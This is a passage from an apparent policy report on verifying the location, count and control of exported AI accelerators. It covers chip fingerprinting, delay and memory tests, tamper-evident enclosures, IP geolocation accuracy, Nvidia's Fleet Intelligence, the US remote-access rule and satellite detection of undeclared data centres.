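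Tee and Happel also note that nobody has yet established whether this program's fingerprints change as a chip ages, gets warmer, travels or loses power. A verifier could record the fingerprints under a range of conditions or correct for predictable changes, but would first need to measure those changes. Somebody might also learn to simulate a particular chip well enough to produce its fingerprints without having it. Ruling that out would take repeated attempts at simulation by independent testers, preferably with the manufacturer's help, because the internal workings of these chips are proprietary. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an opponent who defeated some of them could not know which one the next test would use.

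### Why a slow fingerprint cannot fix a location

Signing a number adds little to the journey time, but the fingerprint takes about 2.9 seconds to compute. Light in fibre could travel to the other side of the Earth and back in about a fifth of a second, so a small error in the expected computing time causes a large error in the estimated distance.

If the program finishes 1 per cent sooner than the verifier expects, the reply comes back 29 milliseconds early. That is enough to hide about 2,900 km of extra distance at the usual allowance of 100 km per millisecond, or 4,350 km under the strict bound. For the chip declared in Kuala Lumpur and tested from Singapore, the fastest reply by fibre would take about 35 milliseconds longer if the chip were in Shanghai, a difference that a speed-up of 1.2 per cent would cancel.

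Tee and Happel recognise in general terms that an inconsistent running time would hide extra travel, and that an owner might make the program run faster. They proposed the location test but did not carry it out. The verifier would have to know the shortest possible running time to within 1 millisecond, or about 0.03 per cent, to keep the location error due to computing time below 100 km.

Shortening the program would help more than measuring its running time more precisely. If the program took 29 milliseconds, a 1 per cent speed-up would hide only 29 km of distance. But a run a hundred times shorter would contain far fewer rounds, and nobody knows whether it could still be used to distinguish one H200 from another.

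Combining a fast signature with a slow fingerprint doesn't solve this either, because if the key has been copied, the signature could come from a substitute nearby and the fingerprint from the real chip far away. The combination works only if a single timed reply has to pass both tests. For now, fingerprints look more useful during a visit, when an inspector already knows where the machine is and wants to check whether it is the same one as last time.

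### Topology certificates for rented chips

Alpay and Alpay designed their fingerprint for a customer who rents an accelerator and cannot inspect it. The cloud company might supply a cheaper model or a different machine from the one in the last session. Their program measures how long each processing block takes to reach different regions of the chip's memory. The resulting grid of delays reflects the chip's layout, or topology. The program stores a summary of the measurements, along with the settings and the network evidence about location, in a small file called a topology certificate.

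The certificate includes hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data. If anyone alters the data, the hashes no longer match. A verifier can check them and repeat the final calculation without owning an accelerator. But the hashes only reveal changes made after the program has recorded the measurements, so they don't show that the host ran the program honestly.

Alpay and Alpay tested five rented chips: a V100, an H200 and three Blackwell products, the B200, RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000. The delays were very stable. In 358 measurements of the RTX 5090 during six hours at full load, the delay typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles, about 0.025 per cent of the average.

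The evidence that the method can tell chips apart is weaker. The researchers compared the RTX 5090 with the RTX PRO 6000, and a classifier matched the delay patterns of all 358 processing blocks across the two chips to the correct chip. That 100 per cent accuracy comes from only two chips of different models, which a much simpler test could have separated because they have different numbers of blocks and different amounts of fast memory. Alpay and Alpay say they did not show that the method can separate two chips of the same model, and they rely on earlier fingerprinting research for that. There is therefore no measured error rate for the case an export official cares about most, in which somebody replaces one H100 with another.

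The program may be more useful for checking the type of chip. The V100's memory behaved as a single region. The H200's blocks fell into two groups of 66, and a block took 31 cycles longer to use the other group's memory than its own. The B200, which is made of two pieces of silicon joined together, split into two groups of 74, with an extra delay of 30 cycles between them. These delays are more than 300 times the variation seen in the stability test, so a supplier would struggle to pass off a V100 as a B200 by changing the name the software displays.

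The certificate is weaker evidence of location than it first appears. In the B200 test, the timed replies came from a network port and did not include the fingerprint, which Alpay and Alpay argue prevents another machine from answering for the chip. Including the fingerprint would create the same problem as Tee and Happel's program, because a full measurement takes about 2.5 seconds.

Alpay and Alpay describe the guarantee as "not tamper-proof". Someone with physical control can turn the machine off or refuse to run the program. Alpay and Alpay recommend vendor attestation where it is available and present their method as a check on cooperative hosts. The method could help an auditor who can rent time on a suspicious cloud company's machines but has no right to open them.

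### Counting many chips at once

Verifying 10,000 chips requires 10,000 distinct replies. If every key is still inside its own chip, the verifier can count the valid signatures. But if someone has copied the keys, a single computer could sign for all 10,000, since a signature takes a small fraction of a second. The verifier can make this deception much harder by giving every chip a task that uses its full capacity and requiring all the answers in the same short window.

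Suppose a task takes one chip *T* seconds and the window lasts *W* seconds. One chip can then finish at most ⌊*W*/*T*⌋ tasks, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. If the verifier receives *N* correct answers, the owner must have used at least

*N* / ⌊*W*/*T*⌋

chips. With a 5-second task and a 6-second window, each chip can answer once, so 10,000 correct answers require 10,000 chips. With an 11-second window, 5,000 chips would be enough. As in a delay test, the tasks must be unpredictable.

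The window also has to be the same for every site in the comparison. If an inspector tests one data centre in the morning and another in the afternoon, the same chips might answer for both over the network.

A verifier can also use memory to count chips. If it gives each chip a block of random data that fills more than half the chip's memory, one chip cannot hold the blocks meant for two. Monfared and colleagues tested this on an H100 with 96 GB of memory, using a 60 GB block. At a random moment, the verifier sends a short challenge, and the chip has to compute an answer by reading the block in an unpredictable order. If part of the block is in the host's ordinary memory, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection, which delays the answer.

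In 550 tests, responses took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory than when it was on the chip. That delay is longer than a round trip by fibre to any point on Earth, so the verifier can detect it from far away if the network is reasonably steady. On a route as slow as the one between Seoul and Shanghai in the IAPS data, the verifier would need to know how the route normally behaves to tell a slow network from data missing from the chip.

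Monfared and colleagues also tested three tasks that keep the processor busy:

| Task | What it occupies | Chip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a number that gives a rare result | Processor and memory | T4 | Average 18.8 s, but half the searches took under 13.2 s |
| Long chain of calculations that must run in order | General-purpose circuits | T4 | Average 5.216 s, varying by about 0.018 s |
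| Search using large matrix multiplications | The circuits that do most AI work | H100 | Average 2.3 s when idle, 4.7 s alongside a large language model |

The time a search takes depends on luck, so searches are a poor way to count chips in a single short window. The verifier would have to wait about 87 seconds to give an honest T4 a 99 per cent chance of finishing the first kind of search, and one chip completes between four and five such searches in that time on average. The chain of calculations has a predictable running time, so the window can be much tighter, as long as the task is large enough to fill the chip. The matrix task is a better test of whether a chip is busy with other AI work, because such work roughly doubled the task's running time.

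A verifier counting chips also needs to know their type. The B200 that Alpay and Alpay rented had about 190 GB of memory, enough for three 60 GB blocks, so one B200 might pass a memory test meant for three H100s. Monfared and colleagues suggest including a calculation whose rounding errors differ between chip models. The errors identify the model but not the individual chip, so another chip of the same model could still answer. That may be acceptable for a count, since the other chip exists, but the verifier would not know whether it was the one on the licence.

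The reported experiments examine how a single accelerator behaves. They don't show how a hall of 10,000 would perform when some chips are faulty and all of them share a network. Monfared and colleagues do not give false-alarm or false-clearance rates, and they describe their measurements as indicators, not proofs. Delivering the data would also be difficult. Sending a different 60 GB block to each of 10,000 chips means moving 600 terabytes, which would take more than 13 hours over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, so the verifier would probably need equipment on the site.

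The memory test used little power and barely slowed the language models that still had room to run. Its main drawback is the amount of memory it takes up. A model that needed 48 GB did not fit on the chip alongside the test's 60 GB block. A company would be unlikely to give up most of its chips' memory permanently, but it could accept a short test during planned maintenance. At $3 an hour per chip, occupying 10,000 chips for ten seconds costs about $83 in lost rent, though interrupting a training run would cost more.

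Chips in a cluster also have to communicate, which gives the verifier another source of evidence. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that a cloud company monitor the connections between machines, or that the hardware report them, to detect false statements about how many accelerators a developer uses. This works when the chips need fast links to do their job, but it would not detect a second group of chips that never connects to the first.

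A successful count can show that an owner still has the 10,000 chips it bought, which is what an export official usually wants to know, but it can't show that the owner has no others.

### Sealed enclosures and security modules

A stronger approach is to protect the key with purpose-built hardware. Engineers distinguish tamper-proof hardware, which is supposed to prevent interference, from tamper-evident hardware, which leaves a lasting sign of it. Ansari argues that governments should aim for tamper evidence. But tamper evidence only works if someone inspects the hardware, which may happen months after the chip has left.

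The design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* responds to tampering immediately. It puts one or more AI chips, their memory and a separate security processor, called a guarantee processor, inside a sealed enclosure. If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, it erases the secret keys. A removed chip can still compute, but it can no longer sign a valid reply, so it will fail the next remote test. An optional version would also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The sensors and the erasing mechanism are separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

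The enclosures would complicate repairs. If each one holds eight chips, opening it to replace one erases the keys of all eight, and an authorised technician has to register them again. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, about 45 replacements a year would affect up to 360 chips, and repairs to fans or memory would add to that. The registration process would also need as much protection as the original keys. In the version with fuses, a false trigger from a faulty sensor could destroy eight accelerators, worth up to $33,000 each based on the $264,000 declared for each server shipped to Shanghai Kezhan.

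Ansari notes that putting all the security in one processor also creates a single point of failure. Passing data through that processor may slow the AI chip, though published research has not yet established by how much. He describes an alternative that spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the AI chip itself. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. An opponent would have many blocks to defeat, but each would be exposed on the chip's surface, with no enclosure around it.

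Another proposal is to monitor the cables around the AI chips without changing the chips themselves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway that records a hash of everything entering or leaving a cluster. An auditor can later ask for the original data and check that it matches. The gateway splits the light in the fibre with passive optical parts, and the two sides generate random numbers jointly, so neither has to trust a processor made by the other. The gateway does not identify individual chips, but if a cluster sent its challenges elsewhere to be answered, the messages would have to pass through the gateway, and the auditor would have a record of them.

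These options are at very different stages:

| Hardware | Readiness | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keys in Hopper and later chips | On sale | Already built in |
| Gateway on a cluster's cables | Design | A demonstration device would take a small team of engineers a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts, according to Cankaya and colleagues |
| Enclosure with a guarantee processor that monitors the chip's work | Medium feasibility, according to Scher and Thiergart | 2–5 years |
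| Metering and security blocks built into the chip | Needs research, according to Ansari | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread widely |

Scher and Thiergart, like Ansari, estimate how long development would take if somebody paid for it. Ansari estimates that a programme that began in 2027 would reach a large share of chips between about 2032 and 2035. Baker and colleagues still list the design and manufacture of suitable tamper-proof server enclosures as an open research task, and say many of the technologies they discuss have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

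The price of an enclosure is harder to estimate than the time needed to develop it. Every $1,000 spent on a $264,000 server adds about 0.4 per cent to its cost, so even fairly expensive parts might be affordable. Installation, repairs and independent testing could easily cost more than the parts. Baker and colleagues think some external monitoring devices could be fitted to existing chips, although the strongest would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. If an enclosure is added to a machine already in use, someone also has to confirm that the right chip is inside before sealing it, because the enclosure protects whatever key it contains, even one that was copied earlier.

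## Account, usage and telemetry data

Cloud companies and chip makers already collect records that can help show where a chip is and who uses it. These include account registrations, payments, logins, and monitoring data on how heavily each machine is used. The records take little effort to check, and some contain information about the person using the chip, which a hardware key does not. But they are easy to misread, because most describe an account or a network connection rather than the chip itself.

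| Signal | Who generates it | Claim it bears on | Innocent cause of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's IP address | Network operator, plus a lookup database | Location | The site routes its traffic through another country |
| User's IP address | Network operator, plus a lookup database | Control | An employee is travelling |
| Account registration | Customer | Control | A contractor opened the account |
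| Payment details | Customer and its bank | Control | A parent company pays the bills |
| Software downloads | Vendor's server | Possession | A head office downloads one copy for every site |
| Support requests | Owner, user or repair firm | Possession | The repair firm is in another country |
| Reported load and inventory | Software on the owner's machines | Genuineness, location, possession | Machines are off for maintenance |

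IP lookup appears to be the only one of these signals whose accuracy researchers have measured on a large scale.

### Looking up an IP address

A verifier locates an IP address by looking it up in a commercial database that divides all addresses into ranges and lists one location for each. If a network operator uses a range across a wide area, the database will list the wrong location for many of the addresses in it.

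Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Prefix*, tested four such databases on 37,302 observations from 175 countries, using measurement devices and schools with known positions. On fixed connections the median error was between 3 and 16 km, depending on the database. On mobile networks it was between 179 and 207 km. Large errors were much more common in some regions than in others:

| Region | Share of observations misplaced by more than 100 km |
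|---|---|
| Europe | 9–20% |
| Americas | 8–22% |
| Oceania | 43–46% |
| Asia | 53–61% |
| Africa | 66–72% |

All four databases put fewer than 1 per cent of observations in the wrong country. Asia had the fewest of these errors, so most of its large errors must have been within the correct country. These results are better for export control than they first look, because the country usually matters more than the city.

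These figures may not apply to data centres, which Nabi and colleagues did not report separately. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested lookup databases on network operators' servers, which are more similar to data-centre machines than schools are. Accuracy varied considerably within and between databases, and the size of the error had no apparent link to the size of the country.

Even an error rate of 1 per cent would produce 1,000 false alarms among 100,000 compliant chips. These alarms would cluster, because wrong-country errors are concentrated in particular address ranges and machines in one data centre often share a range. A second database may repeat the first one's mistake. For example, two of the four databases listed satellite users in Fiji as in the United States, with 167 such errors each.

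False clearances are a bigger problem. A virtual private network (VPN) routes traffic through a server elsewhere, so outsiders see only that server's address. Companies routinely use VPNs for security. Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that looked like VPNs or shared gateways, so their figure of under 1 per cent does not apply to chips behind a VPN.

The VPN server may not be where its operator claims either. According to Carnegie Mellon University, a 2018 study by Weinberg and his co-authors estimated the locations of 2,269 proxy servers and found that a third were definitely not in the advertised country and another third might not have been. IPinfo (2025), which sells location data and so has an interest in the result, found mismatches at 17 of 20 VPN providers. According to *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026), some providers make a server appear to be in another country through database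 entries alone, though a standard check of the server's real position will expose this.

IP lookup databases were built for advertising and for speeding up websites, where few people have a strong reason to fake their location. *Internet Location Verification* (2018) criticizes common location methods in general for ignoring the possibility of a knowledgeable person who is motivated to cheat. A chip shouldn't be cleared just because its IP address is in the right country, though an address in the wrong country is a good reason to run a delay test.

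Verifiers sometimes use the official registration of an address instead. Five registries allocate addresses, each for a region about the size of a continent. *WHEREIS* (Beverly, Phokeer and Gasser, 2026) compared the registrations with measured locations and found more than 98 per cent of address blocks consistent. But this comparison would not detect a server moved between Malaysia and China, because both countries belong to the same registry region. The European and Asia-Pacific registries also allow members to use addresses outside their region. An employee of one registry told the researchers that it checks compliance before allocating addresses but has no regular procedure for checking afterwards.

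### Accounts, payments and support requests

A cloud company identifies a customer mainly from the details the customer enters when opening an account. The name, company and address help show who controls the chips, since the account holder can start and stop jobs on them. Like an end-user statement, these details are self-declared, so their reliability depends on how well the provider checks them. A provider that compares a company's registration papers with a public register knows much more about its customers than one that accepts any working email address.

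Payment details are usually better evidence, because a bank has identified the payer for its own reasons. But the payer and the user can be different companies. A parent may pay for a subsidiary, an investor for a start-up, or a broker for a client it does not name. Quartz's *Nvidia chips are banned in China*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, described engineers in China who used restricted chips abroad through brokers, some of them paying anonymously with cryptocurrency. When a broker pays, the provider may have a complete payment record that identifies only the broker.

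Software downloads and support requests can point to whoever has the machine. When someone downloads a driver from the vendor's website, the vendor can log the IP address and account. A support request is more specific because it often includes a serial number. If a company in Shanghai asked for help with a rack sold to Malaysia, the vendor would have the same kind of lead that Bloomberg got from the loan filing.

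The vendor would still have to find out whether the company held the rack or only rented access to it, since a remote customer can report a fault in a machine it has never seen. The absence of downloads and support requests is weak evidence, because an owner can copy one download to thousands of servers and a reliable machine may never need support.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Software that reports continuously from every server gives a fuller picture. Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, is a free service meant mainly to help operators find overheating, faulty or idle chips. Export officials are interested in it because it also produces an inventory.

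The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server and enrols the server with the service. According to NVIDIA's page for the agent, it monitors each accelerator's power, temperature, clock speed, use, memory and errors; the host's processor, memory, disk and network use; and the machine's drivers, network links and software containers. The agent sends its readings to NVIDIA's cloud service, where the customer can view the whole fleet. NVIDIA's general-release post describes the agent as read-only, which means it cannot change the host's settings.

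The service also attests chips, daily or on request. The agent sends each chip's signed statement to a second Nvidia service, which compares it with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. This works only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, can report their readings but not attest through the tool. At the Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, the tool could therefore have attested the Blackwell rack, if someone there had installed it, but not the 32 servers with H200 chips. According to Nvidia's installation guide, this attestation is for machines outside confidential-computing mode, so owners don't need to turn that mode on.

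How the service establishes location is much less clear. Nvidia's general-release post mentions only "compute zones", groups of servers enrolled at the same physical or cloud site. It does not explain how anyone confirms where the site is, and passing attestation does not confirm the zone. Nvidia's release notes for a test version of the agent list a new feature for setting the compute zone on the agent. That suggests the operator can choose the zone label, in which case it is one more declaration. Deccan Chronicle reported that Nvidia's location software timed signals between machines, which would be stronger evidence, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* describes the result as an approximate location. Nvidia may use both zone labels and signal timing, but its post does not describe measuring delays.

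Early accounts presented the software as voluntary. TechSpot's launch report described an agent that the customer manages and a dashboard that shows where chips are by zone. 3DTested's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* stressed that the software only observes, so Nvidia could not use it to switch off a chip found in China. An Nvidia product page from December 2025 describes what looks like the same service under the name GPU Health. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported that the software went on general release in May 2026.

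### From optional to mandatory

On 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang was due to face congressional investigators, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. It is meant to let them "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to the press release quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Bloomberg called the overhaul a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (2026).

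Nvidia did not name the providers, but Moran (2026), in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs*, suggests that they could include Australia's IREN and the Dutch-based Nebius. IREN had tried the service before its general release, so the requirement may change little for some of these companies. It will matter more for neoclouds that would not have installed the agent by choice.

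Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre accelerators. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million AI chips in total, about 200 times as many, but that includes other companies' chips and those of owners to whom the new requirement does not apply, such as US cloud companies. Megaspeed is a more informative comparison because this one customer had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, more than Nvidia's minimum figure for the tool's worldwide coverage.

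The quality of the evidence will depend on details that Nvidia has not announced, including when the requirement takes effect, whether it covers chips already in use, and what happens to a provider that refuses. Nvidia has also not described the audits. BIS might see live data, receive a report that the provider downloads from its dashboard, or send an officer to compare the dashboard with the machines in the data hall. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, so such a comparison is at least possible.

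Like an inspection, an audit would have to start from sales records to find missing chips. If a neocloud has bought 10,000 Blackwell chips and the tool attests 9,400, the neocloud has to account for the other 600. Without the sales figure, the dashboard would show no problem, because the neocloud decides which servers to enrol. The manufacturer's sales records would still omit chips bought second-hand or from another manufacturer.

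### INF Tech and Indosat

Even a perfect inventory of chips would not reveal who uses them. In 2025 INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, got access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips that no seller could have legally shipped to China without a licence. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* summarises the deal. Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, bought the chips from Nvidia and sold 32 GB200 racks for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company. Inspur, a Chinese firm on the US trade blacklist, owned a third of Aivres's parent. Indosat bought the racks after Aivres helped it secure INF Tech as a customer.

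Summaries of the case differ on where the racks went. PC Gamer wrote that they reached "Chinese shores", but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* says a company in Jakarta operates them. The Wall Street Journal's subheading, reproduced in The Wire China's *The Daily Roundup* (2025), says the chips were in Indonesia, ready to help a Shanghai-based group. PC Gamer seems to have mistaken remote use of the chips for delivery to China.

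A location check, an inspection and an attestation request should therefore all have produced correct results and raised no alarm. The chips were genuine, they were in Indonesia, and Indosat had them, but INF Tech had much of the control. Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement complied with US rules at the time. INF Tech said it did no military research, and Indosat's chief executive said that foreign customers faced the same regulation whether they were American or Chinese.

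Larger companies have made similar arrangements. The Decoder relayed a report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to use around 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia. Benzinga (2025) reported that Tencent rented Blackwell chips near Osaka from the Japanese company Datasection. Control can also change hands after an inspector has left, through a new contract and without moving the hardware. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* reported that a Beijing firm took over a lease on 200 AI servers that a Malaysian data centre had earmarked for an American cloud company.

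### The remote-access rule

Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that BIS had already warned in May 2025 that supplying a cloud provider that trains models for companies headquartered in China was a sign of possible military-intelligence or weapons use. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes further by requiring a licence based on who gets the computing power and how much they get.

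It sets the limit in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or roughly 15,800 TPP. The threshold of 12 million TPP therefore corresponds to

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

At the sustained speed assumed earlier for the EU's threshold, that many H100s would take just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. INF Tech's 2,304 chips would have been well over the limit even if each had been no faster than an H100.

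The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones that share work. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries whose companies are covered, and the rule also covers companies from Macau. It applies to companies whose ultimate parent is in one of these places, and to access through an intermediary. A narrow exclusion covers systems that recommend products or posts, if the operator reports its use. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is also needed when a data centre's computing power is used to train models that will be supplied to covered companies, so an intermediary cannot avoid the rule by doing the training itself.

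The identity checks run through the supply chain:

1. The supplier asks whether any of the data centre's customers are covered companies.
2. The data centre checks its customers, including their direct and indirect owners.
3. The supplier obtains records of those checks and keeps them.
4. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before it ships.
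5. If the sale needs no licence, the supplier tells the buyer that serving covered companies above the limit later would need one.

Under the last of these steps, a change of customer can mean that chips already installed abroad need a licence, as in the Malaysian lease. Data centres that were already serving covered companies above the limit when the rule took effect have 90 days to get a licence, which by a simple count gives them until 17 February 2027.

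These checks give BIS a paper trail on control, which it lacked before. Their main weakness is that the data centre investigates its own paying customers and reports to a supplier with an interest in selling it more chips. Tom's Hardware also reports that Nvidia warned neoclouds to limit Chinese clients to 49 per cent. If that means 49 per cent of capacity, a site with 10,000 H100s could give them 4,900, more than six times the licence threshold.

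The rule may also have a weak legal basis. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule does not define "remote access" and that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but the Senate has not. Nvidia says it supports legislation to give the rule a firmer basis.

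### Finding the end user

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 1,000 H100s to a company registered in Singapore. Delay tests indicate that the chips are in Malaysia, and an inspector finds all of them. But the people who start the jobs log in from Beijing, and a Beijing company pays the bills. These logins and payments suggest that the Singapore company may not be the real customer, or that its ultimate parent is in China, though they don't show where the chips are.

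Each signal has an innocent explanation, so a provider should combine them. It can start with the odds that an account belongs to a covered company and multiply them by a factor for each signal:

new odds = old odds × (share of covered accounts with the signal / share of other accounts with it).

Suppose 5 per cent of accounts belong to covered companies, or odds of 5 to 95. If log-ins from China appear on 60 per cent of their accounts and 5 per cent of others, such log-ins multiply the odds by 12, which raises the probability that an account belongs to a covered company to 39 per cent. If Chinese payers appear on 50 per cent of covered accounts and 10 per cent of others, finding one as well multiplies the odds by 5 and raises the probability to 76 per cent. That would justify asking for ownership documents but not closing the account. The calculation assumes that the two signals are independent.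 A Singaporean company with a large office in Beijing would innocently produce both, so the true probability is probably lower.

Resellers weaken this evidence because the cloud company sees the reseller's registration, bank and perhaps network address, while the end user's details are only in the reseller's files. If a sale passes through two or three resellers, the cloud company depends on the least careful of them. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) therefore advises companies to ask who ultimately benefits from the computing as well as who signed the contract.

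Shared accounts can hide how many chips each company uses. If one account rents 1,000 H100s, the provider may be unable to tell whether one company uses them all or ten companies use 100 each. If one Chinese client is served through the account, it could be using 1,000 chips, which is over the limit, or 100, which is far below it. To tell these cases apart, the provider would need separate credentials for each company and a record of how many chips each one used. An end user that spreads its work over several unrelated providers is even harder to find.

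Telemetry like Fleet Intelligence's does little to fill these gaps. It can show that 1,000 chips ran at full load for three weeks, which looks like a training run, but a run for a Malaysian bank could produce the same readings as one for a Chinese laboratory. Load data is mainly useful for checking the accounts. If the accounts show that customers rented 200 chips but 1,000 are busy, the provider has either left a customer off its list or is using the other chips itself.

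A stronger regime would require every reseller, as a condition of resale, to verify its customers, report their identities and owners to the company that operates the chips, and keep log-in and usage records for a fixed period. An auditor could then pick accounts at random and trace each one to a real business. This would make brokers and anonymous payment much less useful to covered companies, though a well-prepared front company with its own staff and bank account could still pass the checks.

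### The privacy objection

Even customers who have done nothing wrong have reasons to dislike such records. A list of who rents how many chips reveals which companies are planning large models, and hourly load figures can reveal when a training run starts, fails or finishes. Fleet Intelligence sends the readings to Nvidia, which also sells chips to the customer's competitors, and Nvidia's records may then reach a US government agency. A foreign government may object to US access even when the customer does not.

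Nvidia has itself argued against outside access to chips, though on security grounds. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reported that in August 2025, when some policymakers wanted remote shut-off features in exported chips, the company replied that these would give hackers a way in. Nvidia also says it does not install secret tracking devices. It says customers install the Fleet Intelligence agent knowingly, can read its source code and can write sample output to a local file to see what it collects. According to Nvidia, the agent collects only data about the machine and its state.

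This is a reasonable reply to the fear of a hidden backdoor, but it was easier to make when the service was optional. If a neocloud has to run the agent to keep buying chips, it can inspect the code but can hardly refuse to send the data.

Verification needs less information than Nvidia or a cloud company could collect. To apply the remote-access rule, an official has to know who the customer is, who owns it and how much computing power it can use, but not what is in its models or training data. Banks already identify their customers under anti-money-laundering laws, and a cloud company renting out hundreds of accelerators has far fewer customers to check than a bank. Inventory checks could use only a chip's identity, site and date of last reply, leaving the load figures with the operator unless an investigator had a specific reason to ask for them. An independent auditor could hold the customer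 list and give BIS only the total for each covered country, though BIS would then have to trust the auditor to identify every customer correctly.

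## Finding undeclared chips from outside

If a data centre appears in no registry and on no customer list, nobody will know to run a delay test or an audit on it. To find it, outsiders can look for the electricity, cooling, building and staff that a large group of AI chips needs. This works fairly well for the largest sites but gets much harder as sites shrink.

### What an outsider can observe

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What the observer needs | Main weakness |
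|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Cooling equipment, generators, substations, construction work | No help from the host country | Small sites look ordinary |
| Infrared images | Whether a site is giving off heat | A clear sky | Factories are hot too |
| Electricity records | A large, steady load | The utility's cooperation | Other businesses have steady loads |
| Ground sensors | Vibration, noise, electromagnetic emissions | Access to land near the site | They need a suspected site to begin with |
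| Building permits | Address, owner, generator capacity | A local authority that publishes them | A secret site may have none, or false ones |
| Insiders | Address, purpose, number of chips | Someone willing to talk | Few people may know, and some may lie |

Satellite images are the usual starting point. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute maps AI data centres, lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup diesel generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Images taken months apart also show when builders cleared the land and put on the roof. Satellite images do not show which chips are inside or who uses them.

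Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so an infrared image can help show whether a finished building is running. It cannot reveal chips in storage, because they give off no heat. In their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say that large AI sites generally have distinctive heat signatures. Landsat-8 has an infrared resolution of 100 metres, while the commercial HotSat-2 achieves 3.5 metres by day or night, according to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*

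Electricity records can expose a cluster of AI chips in what looks like an ordinary building. A cluster draws about the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less after closing time. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and chemical plants also have steady loads, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). They cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a total capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, so a large load alone doesn't show that a site holds AI chips.

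The biggest sites also need high-voltage lines, which satellites can photograph. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, in case someone has turned one into a data centre and kept its power supply. But a state could avoid the public grid altogether. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing between tens and the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

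Ground sensors detect the vibration of compressors and fans, including underground ones that cameras cannot see. The sensors have to be close to the site, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a whole country.

Permits are often more informative than images. In the United States, data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include the number of generators, the building plans and the owner's name. Generator capacity is often close to the site's peak power, though less reliably at the largest AI sites. Rules on publishing these applications differ between local authorities and even more between countries.

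Outsiders cannot see the traffic between chips, which would be strong evidence of a training run. During training, chips constantly exchange partial results to stay on the same version of the model. These messages travel over cables inside the cluster and never reach the internet. The outside connection carries occasional transfers of data and software, which could belong to any business, and the cluster can run without that connection.

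### How Epoch AI finds and measures sites

Epoch AI's mapping project gives a good idea of how much outsiders can find with public sources. Its researchers usually learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or other databases, then look for it in images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings as similar to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They look for permits and company statements to confirm the details, and sometimes use drone video or infrared images to see whether a site is operating.

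To estimate a site's size, the researchers identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units. A model based on the specifications of hundreds of products gives each unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. The next step is

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity used by the computers and their network equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

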